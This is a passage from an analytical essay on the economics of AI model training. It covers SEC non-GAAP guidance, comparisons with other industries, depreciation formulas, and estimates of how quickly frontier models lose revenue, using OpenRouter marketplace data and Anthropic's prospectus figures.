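Companies often publish profit measures of this kind, which depart from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff answers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, says that such a measure could mislead if it leaves out "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses necessary to operate a registrant's business". A registrant is a company that files with the SEC. The staff last revised the guidance in December 2022, according to a 2026 KPMG handbook.

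Most of that wording fits a profit figure that excludes training:

- **Recurring.** The staff count any operating expense that "occurs repeatedly or occasionally, including at irregular intervals". Developers release new models every few months, so training easily qualifies.
- **Operating.** Accounting standards already treat research and development as an operating expense.
- **Cash.** A developer that rents its chips pays for training in cash. One that owns them records much of the cost as depreciation, which is not a cash expense in the year the chips are used.
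- **Normal and necessary.** The staff look at how an expense relates to the company's operations, revenue, strategy and industry. Here the answer depends on what would happen to revenue if the company stopped training, and Amodei and Anthropic's prospectus both suggest that it would suffer badly.

Many companies quote earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A developer that trains on its own chips can exclude much of its training cost by using this measure, without making any special adjustment, because the cost of the chips is recorded as depreciation.

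A company also couldn't get around the problem by calling training a one-off cost. SEC rules don't allow a company to describe a charge as non-recurring if a similar one is reasonably likely within two years. Explaining the adjustment wouldn't necessarily help, because SEC staff believe that some measures are misleading even with detailed disclosure.

A different part of the guidance would apply to Amodei's profit per model. To calculate it, a company would have to capitalise costs that it must expense in its accounts. The staff call an adjustment "individually tailored" if it changes when a company recognises a cost, and say that such adjustments may mislead. So a listed company that wanted to show investors that each model earns back its cost would have to be careful about how it presented the calculation.

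The guidance doesn't ban profit figures that exclude training. The staff write that such measures could mislead, depending on each company's circumstances. The guidance covers what companies publish or file, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic showed their two versions of profit to private investors. It also doesn't support Zitron's complaint about gross margin, because a gross margin that leaves out research follows the standard rules.

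When Anthropic filed publicly, it reported an adjusted operating profit that still deducted the cost of training. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that put this profit at $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting rules. The adjusted figure left out about $2.3 billion of other costs. The SEC's example concerns costs paid in cash, so it doesn't cover the exclusion of shares given to staff.

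### How other industries treat similar spending

Amodei compared training to drug research. A drug company pays for research long before it has a drug to sell, most of its projects fail, and each pill costs little to make. It also has to keep finding new drugs as its patents expire. American drug companies deduct research costs from profit immediately, and the large ones generally deduct them from adjusted earnings too. But a patent usually protects a successful drug for ten years or more after it goes on sale. A drug company that stopped doing research would keep earning for much of that time, so its research is closer to an investment than training is.

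Film studios account for costs much as Amodei's example would require. A studio capitalises the cost of making a film and amortises it as the film earns its expected revenue. This suits films because each has its own audience and a new release doesn't make last year's film worse, whereas a new AI model takes customers from the one before it. Video games fall in between. A game sold once is like a film, but players of an online game with a monthly fee tend to leave if the developer stops adding to it.

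Maintenance is the clearest case of a cost that a company can't avoid, because an airline that stops maintaining its aircraft has to stop flying them. Training resembles maintenance only in this respect. Maintenance restores an engine to its earlier condition, and its cost rises with the hours flown. A model's weights don't wear out. They lose value because other models improve, and repair can't restore that value.

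Carmakers have to redesign their models every few years because rivals do, and a company that kept selling the same car would gradually lose buyers. In the United States, carmakers expense the cost of designing a car and capitalise the tools and moulds that build it, which they write off over the years the model is in production. Paying for the next model is a permanent part of the business, but each model also has to repay its own cost. Carmaking is the closest match of the four, and it suggests that training can be both a running cost for the company and an investment in each model. The main difference is that a frontier model may have a better successor within months, while a car stays on sale for five years or more.

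### Replies to the running-cost view

Some training does more than keep existing customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the same report that Tsai quotes, and growth that large is hard to describe as upkeep. Amodei said on the podcast that, at any given time, some uses have become possible only in the last three months, and that companies build new products on them. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expect Anthropic to spend its margins on new models that extend its lead, which is a form of investment.

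Investors in factories deal with this by separating spending that maintains output from spending that raises it. The same method could work for training. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model and its revenue rises from $20 billion to $30 billion, when a $6 billion model would have kept revenue at $20 billion. Then $6 billion is a running cost and $4 billion is an investment. By this method, a profit figure that excludes all training costs overstates profit, and one that deducts them all understates the profit of a growing company. The margins of −51 percent and worse in the table are too low for the same reason.

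But no one can observe the $6 billion, because one model does both jobs. The amount also depends on what other companies do. If rivals doubled their training budgets, the developer might need to spend $9 billion to keep its position, and its profit would fall by $3 billion even though it had changed nothing itself.

The running cost would therefore fall if everyone spent less. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does. On this reply, training is more like advertising by two rival drinks companies, each spending heavily because the other does, than like rent, which a landlord collects whatever other tenants do.

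The reply is sound but incomplete, because an industry-wide slowdown might not bring the companies the profits they had hoped for. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, argues that a lead in AI lasts only months, because rivals catch up and can train cheaper models on the outputs of expensive ones. Developers of freely available models then push prices towards zero. He calls this the "Airline Scenario", in which a technology is enormously useful to its customers but earns its suppliers almost nothing. If the leaders slowed down but these developers didn't, the leaders would lose the advantage that lets them charge more. Even if everyone stopped at once, companies with similar models would compete mainly on price.

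Amodei answers that models differ more than cloud computing services do, in their style and in the kinds of coding they are good at. If he is right, a slowdown would let the leading companies keep a reasonable margin, provided customers were still willing to pay for those differences after the cheaper models had caught up.

The last reply is that older models keep bringing in revenue. Amodei said on the same podcast that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer much. Someone who uses one to draft letters may have no reason to switch to a rival whose model is better at mathematics. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026. Many of them might stay for a good while if the company stopped training new models.

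Anthropic is more exposed than OpenAI to customers switching to a rival. Kedrosky notes that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses that reach its models through their own software. These customers can often switch by changing a few lines of code, and they have reason to whenever a rival offers a better or cheaper model. Training may therefore be partly an investment in new business in the case of OpenAI's subscribers, but for most of Anthropic's customers it is closer to a running cost of keeping them.

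## The view that a model is an asset to be written off within months

A third view lies between the other two. Like the investment view, it objects to charging a growing company for the whole cost at once. But it holds that a frontier model earns money only for months, so spreading the cost over many years makes a company look more profitable than it is. On this view, a company should capitalise its development spending and write it off over the months in which its models bring in money. Its reported profit then depends on how long a model earns and how fast the company's spending is growing.

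### How the write-off period changes the result

Suppose a developer's spending grows at a constant rate g, and it writes off each dollar evenly over L years. At any moment, it is charging a share 1/L of everything it spent in the past L years. The older spending was smaller. If the developer now spends S a year, then t years ago it was spending S × e<sup>−gt</sup>. Adding up the last L years and dividing by L gives

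yearly charge = S × (1 − e<sup>−gL</sup>) / (gL)

Amodei put the growth of computing at about threefold a year, which is a continuous growth rate, g, of about 1.1. If spending grows at that rate, the charge is 77 percent of current spending when the developer writes models off over six months, 61 percent over one year and 29 percent over three years. If spending doesn't grow, the charge equals current spending for any life, because the developer spent the same amount in earlier periods.

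A hypothetical company has revenue of $10 billion, pays $4 billion to serve its customers, and spends $8 billion on training, an amount that triples every year.

| Treatment of training | Charge for the year ($ billion) | Result for the year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Expensed at once | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Written off over six months | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Written off over one year | 4.9 | +1.1 |
| Written off over three years | 2.3 | +3.7 |

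In every row, the company pays out $2 billion more than it takes in. But if it assumed its models earned for a year when they earned for only six months, it would report a profit of 11 percent of revenue instead of the small loss it should have reported.

The improvement over the first row equals the yearly growth in the value of the models on the company's books. With a three-year life, the company would record its models at about $5.2 billion, and that value would be growing by $5.7 billion a year, the difference between −2.0 and +3.7. Anyone judging the profit therefore has to ask whether the models are really worth $5.2 billion.

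### What happens when spending levels off

Suppose the company now holds its training budget at $8 billion a year, and revenue and serving costs also stay the same. The table shows the result at each date as an annual rate.

| Treatment of training | When spending levels off | Six months later | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensed at once | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
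| Written off over six months | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Written off over one year | +1.1 | −1.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Written off over three years | +3.7 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

All four results reach −$2 billion once the write-off period has passed, because the company is then writing off a full set of equally expensive models. If it wrote models off over three years, it would keep reporting a profit for about eighteen months after spending stopped growing, although it was losing money at the same rate all along.

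If spending fell, the order would reverse. A company that halved its training budget every year and wrote models off over one year would charge 144 percent of its current spending and look less profitable than one that expensed everything immediately.

The example is harsh in holding revenue at $10 billion. Amodei would reply that an $8 billion model will bring in more than its smaller predecessor. If he is right, revenue keeps rising for a while after spending levels off, and the four results still converge on the same figure, but one higher than −$2 billion.

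Once spending is level, as in Amodei's steady state, even someone who treats each model as an asset has to subtract the full cost of training.

### Damodaran's method

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches corporate finance at New York University, has argued for decades that analysts should capitalise research, whatever the accounting rules require. In *Research and Development Expenses*, he argues that if uncertain benefits were reason enough to expense research, companies would also have to expense many ordinary investments in risky businesses.

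In his method, the analyst adds this year's research spending back to the operating profit in the published accounts and chooses a useful life for the research. The analyst then spreads each earlier year's spending evenly over that life and subtracts the shares that fall in this year. The spending not yet charged becomes a "research asset", which counts as part of the company's invested capital.

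In *Research and Development Expenses*, Damodaran applies this to Boeing's 1997 accounts with a ten-year life, because aircraft sell for a long time. Boeing spent $1.9 billion on research that year, and the charge for earlier research was $1.3 billion, so the adjustment raised operating profit from $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. The research asset was $8.6 billion. For the German software company SAP, Damodaran used a five-year life. SAP had spent €1,020 million and the charge was €903 million, so the adjustment added €117 million to profit. The formula above adds little when a company's research budget has grown slowly, as SAP's had.

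*The Little Book of Valuation* notes that the adjustment is larger for assets with longer lives, so it matters more for drug companies than for software companies. The adjustment doesn't change cash flow, but Damodaran makes it because it separates earnings on existing assets from spending on growth. At Boeing, it raised the share of after-tax operating profit reinvested in the business from 5 percent to 51 percent.

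An analyst who used the method on an AI company would have to change its timing. Damodaran starts charging for research the year after the spending. With a one-year life, this year's charge is all of last year's spending and none of this year's, as in Amodei's example. For the company above, whose spending triples, the charge would be a third of $8 billion, and the result would be +$3.3 billion instead of +$1.1 billion. A frontier model may have lost most of its customers by the time the charge begins, whereas a year's delay hardly matters for an aircraft. An analyst could avoid that delay by using quarterly or monthly figures.

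Damodaran recommends an immediate write-off when a company abandons a product. For an AI developer, that would cover failed training runs and models it never releases.

In June 2026, Damodaran used the method on SpaceX, a rocket maker that also had a large AI business, having bought the AI developer xAI. *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (Damodaran, 2026) turns a reported operating loss of $2.57 billion for 2025 into earnings of $4 billion before interest, tax and research. SpaceX had spent almost $9 billion on research and development, so the $4 billion appears to be what remained after deducting about $2.4 billion for earlier years' research.

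AI accounted for $5.1 billion of that research spending. If all of it went into models that lose 96 percent of their value in a year, and the spending doubled annually, the charge for AI alone would be about $4.2 billion. SpaceX's adjusted earnings would then be about $2 billion at most, before any charge for research on rockets and satellites. A single useful life can't be right for all the research at a company that builds both satellite networks and chatbots.

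Damodaran said on the podcast Excess Returns (*Full Transcript*) that as long as accountants treat research as an operating expense, any young, fast-growing technology company "will look like it's losing money". But he doesn't think capitalising research makes the AI business a good one. He lowered his estimate of the eventual operating margin of SpaceX's AI business from 45 percent to 25 percent because competition and the cost of serving customers were pushing down gross margins, which capitalising research doesn't change.

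Anthropic's accounts give an analyst less to work with than Boeing's. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found little sign of the company's computing investment in its capital spending or debt, despite its large computing commitments. To build a research asset for Anthropic, an analyst would have to start with its computing expense and subtract the part spent on serving customers.

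### Two assets with different lives

A single write-off period doesn't suit all development spending, because the spending buys different things. Some of it pays for one model, but a developer also learns how to train the next one and keeps its data, its software and often the base model from which it makes later versions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore separate the model version, a set of weights fixed at release, from the capability that a developer carries forward into later versions. Both assets suffer economic depreciation, meaning they lose value with age whatever schedule an accountant uses, but at very different speeds.

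Zhang and colleagues use weekly sales on a marketplace for AI models to estimate that a model version loses 96 percent of its value in a year, or 3.2 log points. Their estimates range from 2.4 to 3.6 log points, depending on the measure. For a company whose spending triples every year, a loss of 3.2 log points a year produces the same charge as writing the spending off evenly over about seven months.

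They estimate that carried-forward capability loses 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or roughly 40 to 50 percent. They looked for months in which a developer's own release moved its benchmark scores well ahead of the average of the five leading developers. They found 47 such jumps among 22 developers between March 2024 and October 2026, and measured how fast the lead closed. On average, the lead fell from 0.51 standard deviations of capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

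This second rate is much less certain than the first. The main estimate is 0.74 log points a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.42. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the larger jumps, the estimate was 0.47, and the interval included zero. The revenue that developers gained from a jump did not measurably decline within a year, which would suggest a longer life, but that estimate is also imprecise.

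A lead over rivals is also an imperfect measure of know-how. A developer that is always level with its rivals has no lead, but it would be far behind if it had to start again without its data and methods. And a lead can close because rivals improved on their own, even though the developer's methods are as useful to it as before. Measuring the lead helps investors judge how long know-how earns extra revenue, but it doesn't show how much a developer would have to spend to replace that know-how.

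The worked company's profit depends on how much of its $8 billion budget goes into versions and how much builds capability that carries forward. When an asset loses value at a constant rate δ and the budget grows at a steady rate g, the charge is δ / (g + δ) of current spending. If all the money went into versions, the charge would be $6.0 billion and the company would break even. If it all built carried-forward capability that lost 0.6 log points a year, the charge would be $2.8 billion and the profit $3.2 billion. An equal split would give a profit of $1.6 billion.

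### How much of the spending adds anything

A company that replaces a worn-out machine with an identical one has invested money, but it has no more machines than before. In economics, gross investment is the total spent on such assets, and net investment is the part that adds to the stock.

Let I be yearly spending on models and K the value of the models a developer has. Each year the stock gains I and loses δK. If spending grows steadily at rate g, the stock grows at g as well, so gK = I − δK. That gives K = I / (g + δ), and

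net investment / gross investment = g / (g + δ)

Zhang and colleagues assume growth of 0.5 to 1.0 log points a year and depreciation of 3.2 log points a year for each model version. Net investment is then 14 to 24 percent of spending, and the rest replaces value that competitors have destroyed. If a developer instead used a depreciation rate of 0.40 log points, which US statisticians apply to software that companies write for their own use, net investment would appear to be 56 to 71 percent of spending.

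No one can directly observe how much of a training bill is upkeep, but this estimate puts it at between $7.6 billion and $8.6 billion of every $10 billion that a developer spends on model versions. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss of a version's market share, so they define upkeep as what a developer must spend to hold its share. That is a demanding definition, because holding the same share of a growing market brings in more revenue every year.

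A write-off rate of 3.2 log points is probably too fast for a company that wants to match each model's cost with the revenue it earns, because a model's revenue falls more slowly than its market share if the whole market grows. National accountants record that difference separately, as a gain in the value of every existing model. A company that spread its costs in proportion to actual revenue, as film studios do, would write its models off more slowly.

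The price of a given level of capability has been falling by about 70 percent a year, so a developer gets more capability for each dollar than it did the year before. After adjusting for this, Zhang and colleagues put net investment in versions at no more than 35 to 41 percent of gross investment, which means most of the spending is still replacement.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Zhang and colleagues apply the two-asset account to OpenAI and Anthropic, using figures that Epoch AI compiled from company statements and press reports. They count spending on research computing as the investment, which was $8.3 billion at OpenAI and $4.1 billion at Anthropic. From each company's revenue, they subtract the cost of inference and the year's depreciation of its models. The first three rows assume that carried-forward capability loses 0.65 log points a year.

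| How the spending divides | OpenAI's result ($ billion) | Anthropic's result ($ billion) | Net investment as a share of spending (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it builds versions | −3.2 | −1.6 | 19%, 24% |
| Half builds versions | −1.8 | −0.8 | 36%, 42% |
| A tenth builds versions | −0.6 | −0.2 | 49%, 57% |
| A tenth builds versions, and carried-forward capability loses only 0.25 log points a year | +1.0 | +0.5 | 69%, 74% |
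| All of it loses value at the official software rate | +0.6 | +0.4 | 65%, 72% |

If the companies expensed all their research computing, as they do in their accounts, the results would be about −$4.7 billion for OpenAI and −$2.5 billion for Anthropic. So the choice of accounting method can improve OpenAI's result by more than $5 billion without changing what it pays.

Whether the companies show a shortfall or a surplus depends on the depreciation rate. Both fall short in the first three rows and show a surplus in the last two. At 0.5 log points, the slow end of the measured range for carried-forward capability, with a tenth of the spending on versions, both results are close to zero. The rate in the fourth row is below that range, though within the wide interval around the main estimate. The official software rate was not meant for an asset that loses most of its value in a year.

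The sign is less sensitive to the objection about dollars and market share. If all the spending built versions but those versions lost only 1.3 log points a year, or 73 percent, OpenAI would still fall short by about $1.8 billion and Anthropic by about $0.8 billion.

OpenAI's result depends heavily on the treatment of free ChatGPT users, who accounted for about $3.5 billion of its $8.0 billion inference bill. Counting only inference for paying users gives OpenAI a surplus of at least $0.3 billion in every row. There is a case for treating free use as marketing, since some free users later subscribe, but it would still be a cost to OpenAI.

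These results are not profits, because the calculation leaves out salaries, offices and advertising. It also omits researchers' pay from the investment, and including it would increase the depreciation. Even the surpluses in the last two rows are small compared with what either company spends on staff. On these figures, the speed of write-offs can't explain the companies' 2025 losses.

### Models in the national accounts

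Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure gross domestic product (GDP). If they treat training as an expense, the computing a company rents is a used-up input that adds nothing to GDP beyond the sales it supports. If they treat training as an investment, the model counts as a product in its own right and GDP is higher.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate total US AI production by adding training and research to inference. Their policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), puts this "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025 and urges statistics agencies to set up satellite accounts, supplementary tables published alongside the main national accounts. Brookings' *Counting AI* also proposes including AI investment in US national statistics, and treats this as part of the wider problem of measuring intangible capital. The international standard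 for national accounts, revised in 2025, now treats data as capital too.

GDP counts gross investment, so spending on a model that replaces an obsolete one raises GDP as much as the same spending on a model that adds something new. GDP treats machines the same way, but the gross figure obscures more for AI models because so much of the spending on them is replacement. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, would show the difference if statisticians used a suitable depreciation rate.

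Official depreciation rates are far too low for model versions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis writes off research by 16 to 22 percent a year in the industries AI developers would belong to, software that companies write for themselves by 33 percent, and packaged software by 55 percent. At 33 percent, a model would keep two thirds of its value after a year, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would keep about 4 percent. They calculate that treating all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing as ordinary software would overstate the companies' combined net investment in 2025 by up to $5.8 billion, and treating it as ordinary research by up to $7.7 billion.

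After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI production grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year. The progress behind that growth also makes last year's models nearly worthless. A satellite account that recorded the growth but depreciated the models like ordinary software would greatly overstate how much AI capital the country has accumulated.

### Why no company discloses the split

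Developers have no accounting reason to work out how much they spend on each asset, because splitting an expense in two would not change their reported profit.

The split would also be hard to calculate, because one payment often buys both assets. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a base model and then makes four versions from it over a year, at $50 million each. It could count the base model as carried-forward capability, since every version reuses it, and assign only $200 million of the $700 million total to versions. Or it could divide the cost of the base model among the four versions and assign the whole $700 million to them. If the developer's spending doubled every year and carried-forward capability lost 0.6 log points a year, the yearly charge would be about 57 percent of spending by the first method and 82 percent by the second.

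Developers probably don't much want to publish the figure either. Rivals could see from it how much of a developer's budget goes into long-term research. Investors would have trouble trusting it, because a company could classify more of its spending as know-how to report a higher profit, and an outsider couldn't easily prove the classification wrong.

The cost of final training runs gives a rough idea of how much research spending goes into individual versions. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing as Zhang and colleagues estimate for the final runs of the versions each company released that year. By that estimate, final runs took less than a tenth of the spending, close to the share that builds versions in the third row of their illustration. The true share could be well above a tenth, because many experiments serve only to choose the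 settings for one model and lose their value with it. It could also be lower, because when a developer reuses a base model for several versions, part of the cost of its final run belongs to the longer-lived asset.

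## How fast a model loses its revenue

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic covered their models' depreciation in 2025 depends largely on one estimate, that a model version loses 96 percent of its value in a year. Zhang and colleagues made this estimate by tracking models weekly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Buyers there pay the developer's list price plus a small fee and can switch models by changing one line of code.

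### Twelve weeks to lose half

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly history, mostly from Internet Archive copies of the site, and multiplied tokens by list prices to estimate the revenue of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. They calculated each version's share of total spending on the site each week. They took capability scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, and counted a version as frontier if its score was in the top tenth of the versions on sale when it appeared. They had at least 26 weeks of sales for 62 frontier versions.

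The decline is measured from week four because a new version gains customers in its first few weeks. The median frontier version lost half of its share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of its starting share. The time to lose half stayed between 10 and 14 weeks under different definitions of a frontier version and different minimum times on sale.

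The 96 percent is a central value. Their range is 2.4 to 3.6 log points a year, where a fall of 0.7 log points halves a quantity, so the loss is between 91 and 97 percent. The low end is based on versions still on sale after a year, so it excludes those that developers withdrew because they did very badly.

OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the usual pattern: it reached 18 percent of the site's paid revenue after its launch in May 2024 and had fallen below 1 percent a year later. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost its share much more abruptly. It held more than 80 percent in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor.

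### Why dollars can hold up while share collapses

Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median frontier version still on sale after a year had lost 91 percent of its share of that revenue, but its revenue in dollars had fallen only 8 percent. When Zhang and colleagues instead defined frontier versions as the top tenth of each week's new arrivals, the fall in dollar revenue was 39 percent.

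How much revenue a version keeps depends on how fast its market grows. Suppose a version has 10 percent of a market worth $100 million a year, and its share falls by 93 percent over the next year, as the median frontier version's did between its fourth week and its fifty-second. If the market stays the same size, the version's revenue falls from $10 million a year to $700,000. If the market grows, the loss is smaller.

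| Growth of the market over the year | Version's revenue at the end ($ million a year) | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times, as on OpenRouter | 8.9 | −11% |
| 4.5 times, the growth they use for Anthropic | 3.3 | −67% |
| 3 times, the growth they use for OpenAI | 2.2 | −78% |
| None | 0.7 | −93% |

They think the middle rows are more accurate for the whole industry, because OpenRouter's paid revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers. But Anthropic has since grown much faster than 4.5 times a year. According to Sacra, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier. With growth that fast, a model can lose share at the marketplace rate and still bring in steady revenue, but that revenue will fall when growth slows.

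### Where the revenue goes

A model version's price usually stays the same after release. Developers that keep their weights secret changed a version's list price in fewer than 5 percent of months. The price of a given level of capability still falls steeply because new versions offer more for the money, and the old versions lose buyers.

To work out where those buyers go, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a baseline, and assumed that their appeal stayed constant. If the combined share of these versions falls in a given week, the alternatives must have become more attractive by the same amount. The researchers could then divide the loss among the products that gained.

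On average, newer versions from rival developers took 84 percent of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14 percent, and most of the rest went to free services and small models. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

The calculation assumes that a developer's new version draws customers from its old one no more readily than from anyone else's. But customers who have built their software around one company's interface may prefer to stay with that company. After adjusting for this, the researchers attributed 36 percent of the decline to the developer's own newer versions and 79 percent to rivals. These add up to more than 100 percent because the adjusted calculation also shows a small rise in the old version's own appeal, which offset part of the loss.

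The rivals' share also depends on the choice of fixed point. It stays between 76 and 90 percent when the reference versions are 12 to 45 weeks old, but falls to 53 percent when they must be a year old. It is about two thirds if "frontier" means the top tenth of each week's new arrivals. Rivals are the main cause in every variant, but their share varies too much to be stated as precisely as "four fifths".

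A simpler test would compare a version's losses after a rival's release with its losses in periods without one, but there are almost no such periods. GPT-4o faced 74 releases of comparable or better models from other developers over its life, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced 68. A version's share fell by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one. Versions did not lose more share when the rival's model was better. The releases overlap too much to separate their effects, so the attribution of lost share to rivals depends on the accounting.

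Zhang and colleagues found from archived pages for 277 applications that the applications themselves replaced old model versions with new ones. Those that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, which ruled out another explanation, that older models lose share because the applications using them lose users. A new frontier version typically reached an application's ten most-used models within a week of appearing on the site.

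### The pace of releases

A version good enough to rank in the top tenth arrived on the marketplace about eleven times a year, and one in the top quarter about every two weeks. Each leading developer released four to six frontier models a year.

The pace did not slow in 2026. Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 among the models that customers had disliked by the third quarter. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who also quotes a press report that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month. According to the same report, the launch lifted OpenAI's annualised revenue by 35 percent in the quarter to date, after a weak start to the year.

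Zhang and colleagues simulated a market to study why developers release models so often. In the simulation, two developers decide each month whether to pay a fixed cost for an up-to-date version or let the current one age. If a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year and follows its rival within one or two months. If it costs 4 to 6 percent, each releases little more than once a year. If release costs grew much faster than the market, developers would therefore release less often, and each model would stay current for longer.

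### Programming moves quickly and translation hardly moves

OpenRouter sorts requests by use, so Zhang and colleagues could track a version's share of the tokens within each one.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Science | 10% | 15 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
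| Legal | 0.9% | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 |

The differences mostly depend on how much buyers care about capability. Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations, which describe the spread between models. In programming, a model one standard deviation better than another gets about twenty times the share, other things equal, compared with less than twice in trivia. A coding agent with a weak model may fail at its task, while most models can answer a trivia question.

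Predictions of how fast a version would lose share in each use, based on buyers' sensitivity to capability and the speed at which competing models improved, were right on average across twelve uses. They were wrong for translation, where they implied that a version would lose half its share in about 22 weeks. In 2026, the average version used for translation was 25 weeks old, compared with 9 weeks for programming. Versions more than a year old processed 12 percent of translation tokens and 0.2 percent of programming tokens. Translation customers were still adopting a typical version late in its first year, which hid any decline.

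Programming makes up half of the classified traffic, so the overall rate is close to the programming rate. A developer whose customers mostly draft letters or translate documents could expect customers to stay with each model for longer.

### Models stay on sale long after their customers leave

Accountants usually base an asset's useful life on how long a company keeps it in service. This is easy to find out for AI models because developers announce when they will withdraw them. Zhang and colleagues collected the withdrawal schedules for 141 model releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral. The median model stayed available for 16 months overall, 18 at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. Microsoft's cloud service generally withdraws a model 18 months after launch.

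Among the model versions matched to developers' withdrawal schedules, the median one fell to half of its peak share 2.3 months after release, to a tenth after 5.5 months and to a hundredth after a year. Developers gave final notice of withdrawal after a median of 11 months. By then a version had 2.5 percent of its peak share and had earned 88 percent of its total OpenRouter revenue.

A company that based its write-offs on a 16-month service life would therefore spread the cost over many months in which the model earns almost nothing. Under the method US statisticians use to convert service lives into depreciation rates, a 16-month life implies depreciation of 1.24 log points, or 71 percent, a year. After one year, the model would keep 29 percent of its value on the books and about 4 percent in the market.

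### Customers who can't switch so easily

OpenRouter attracts buyers who want the option to switch, especially developers of coding agents. It doesn't capture large companies that negotiate their own contracts with model developers, or people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to replace models more slowly than OpenRouter's buyers do, because they test a model before putting it to work. They expect old versions to lose traffic at least as fast in consumer apps, which usually switch everyone to the new model on release day.

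PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that large customers stay with their supplier. It puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 54 percent of the corporate coding market. Companies have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software, so removing it would take more than replacing the model. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months and argues that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer.

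This argument is about customers' loyalty to Anthropic, which can last even if Anthropic's models are replaced quickly. A company can use Claude Code for years and change the model behind it several times a year. If PitchBook is right, a developer's newer models take more of an old model's lost share among large companies than the 14 to 36 percent measured on OpenRouter, and rivals take less. Old models could lose their revenue just as quickly, but the developer would keep more of it.

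Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp. This is weaker evidence that businesses switch suppliers than it first appears, because businesses can pay both companies at once and some of Anthropic's new customers may never have paid OpenAI. The article also quotes an observer who thinks some freely available models are as good as the expensive ones.

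Price slows the move to better models. In Ramp's breakdown of business spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, which Willison reproduces, Opus 4.8 received 28 percent, Sonnet 4.6 received 8.3 percent, and a model from the more expensive Fable line came third. Willison says this supports the idea that Fable's cost has held it back.

### Anthropic's revenue by age of model

Anthropic's own revenue figures include the customers missing from OpenRouter. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reported that more than 80 percent of the company's current revenue came from models six months old or less. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC on 26 October. Kedrosky, writing about the same filing, dates the figure to the third quarter of 2026 and describes the business as in a race against churn.

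The figure agrees closely with the marketplace rate. Suppose a company releases versions at a steady pace and each loses share at a constant rate δ. The proportion of its revenue that comes from versions less than half a year old is then

1 − e<sup>−δ/2</sup>

This is 80 percent at 3.2 log points a year, 70 percent at 2.4, the low end of the range, and only 18 percent at 0.40, the official software rate. Real releases are less regular than this calculation assumes, and new models take a few weeks to catch on, so the exact match is partly luck. But a company that earned its money from models lasting several years could not get near 80 percent without releasing an extraordinary number of new products in a short time.

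Sacra's figures put Anthropic's revenue at roughly $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so models older than six months earned less than $3.4 billion. If Anthropic counted back from the end of the quarter, those models were already on sale by the end of March and had earned all of the company's $4.7 billion in first-quarter revenue. Their quarterly revenue therefore fell by at least about 28 percent in half a year, while the company's total quarterly revenue grew by a factor of 3.6.

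The 80 percent doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would have lost without the new models. It includes revenue from subscribers who would have been happy with the old Claude but whom Anthropic moved to a newer one, as well as from companies that were about to leave for OpenAI. Azhar's view that new models are the key to Anthropic's growth is plausible, but the age of the models alone can't establish it.

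### What a developer would lose by stopping

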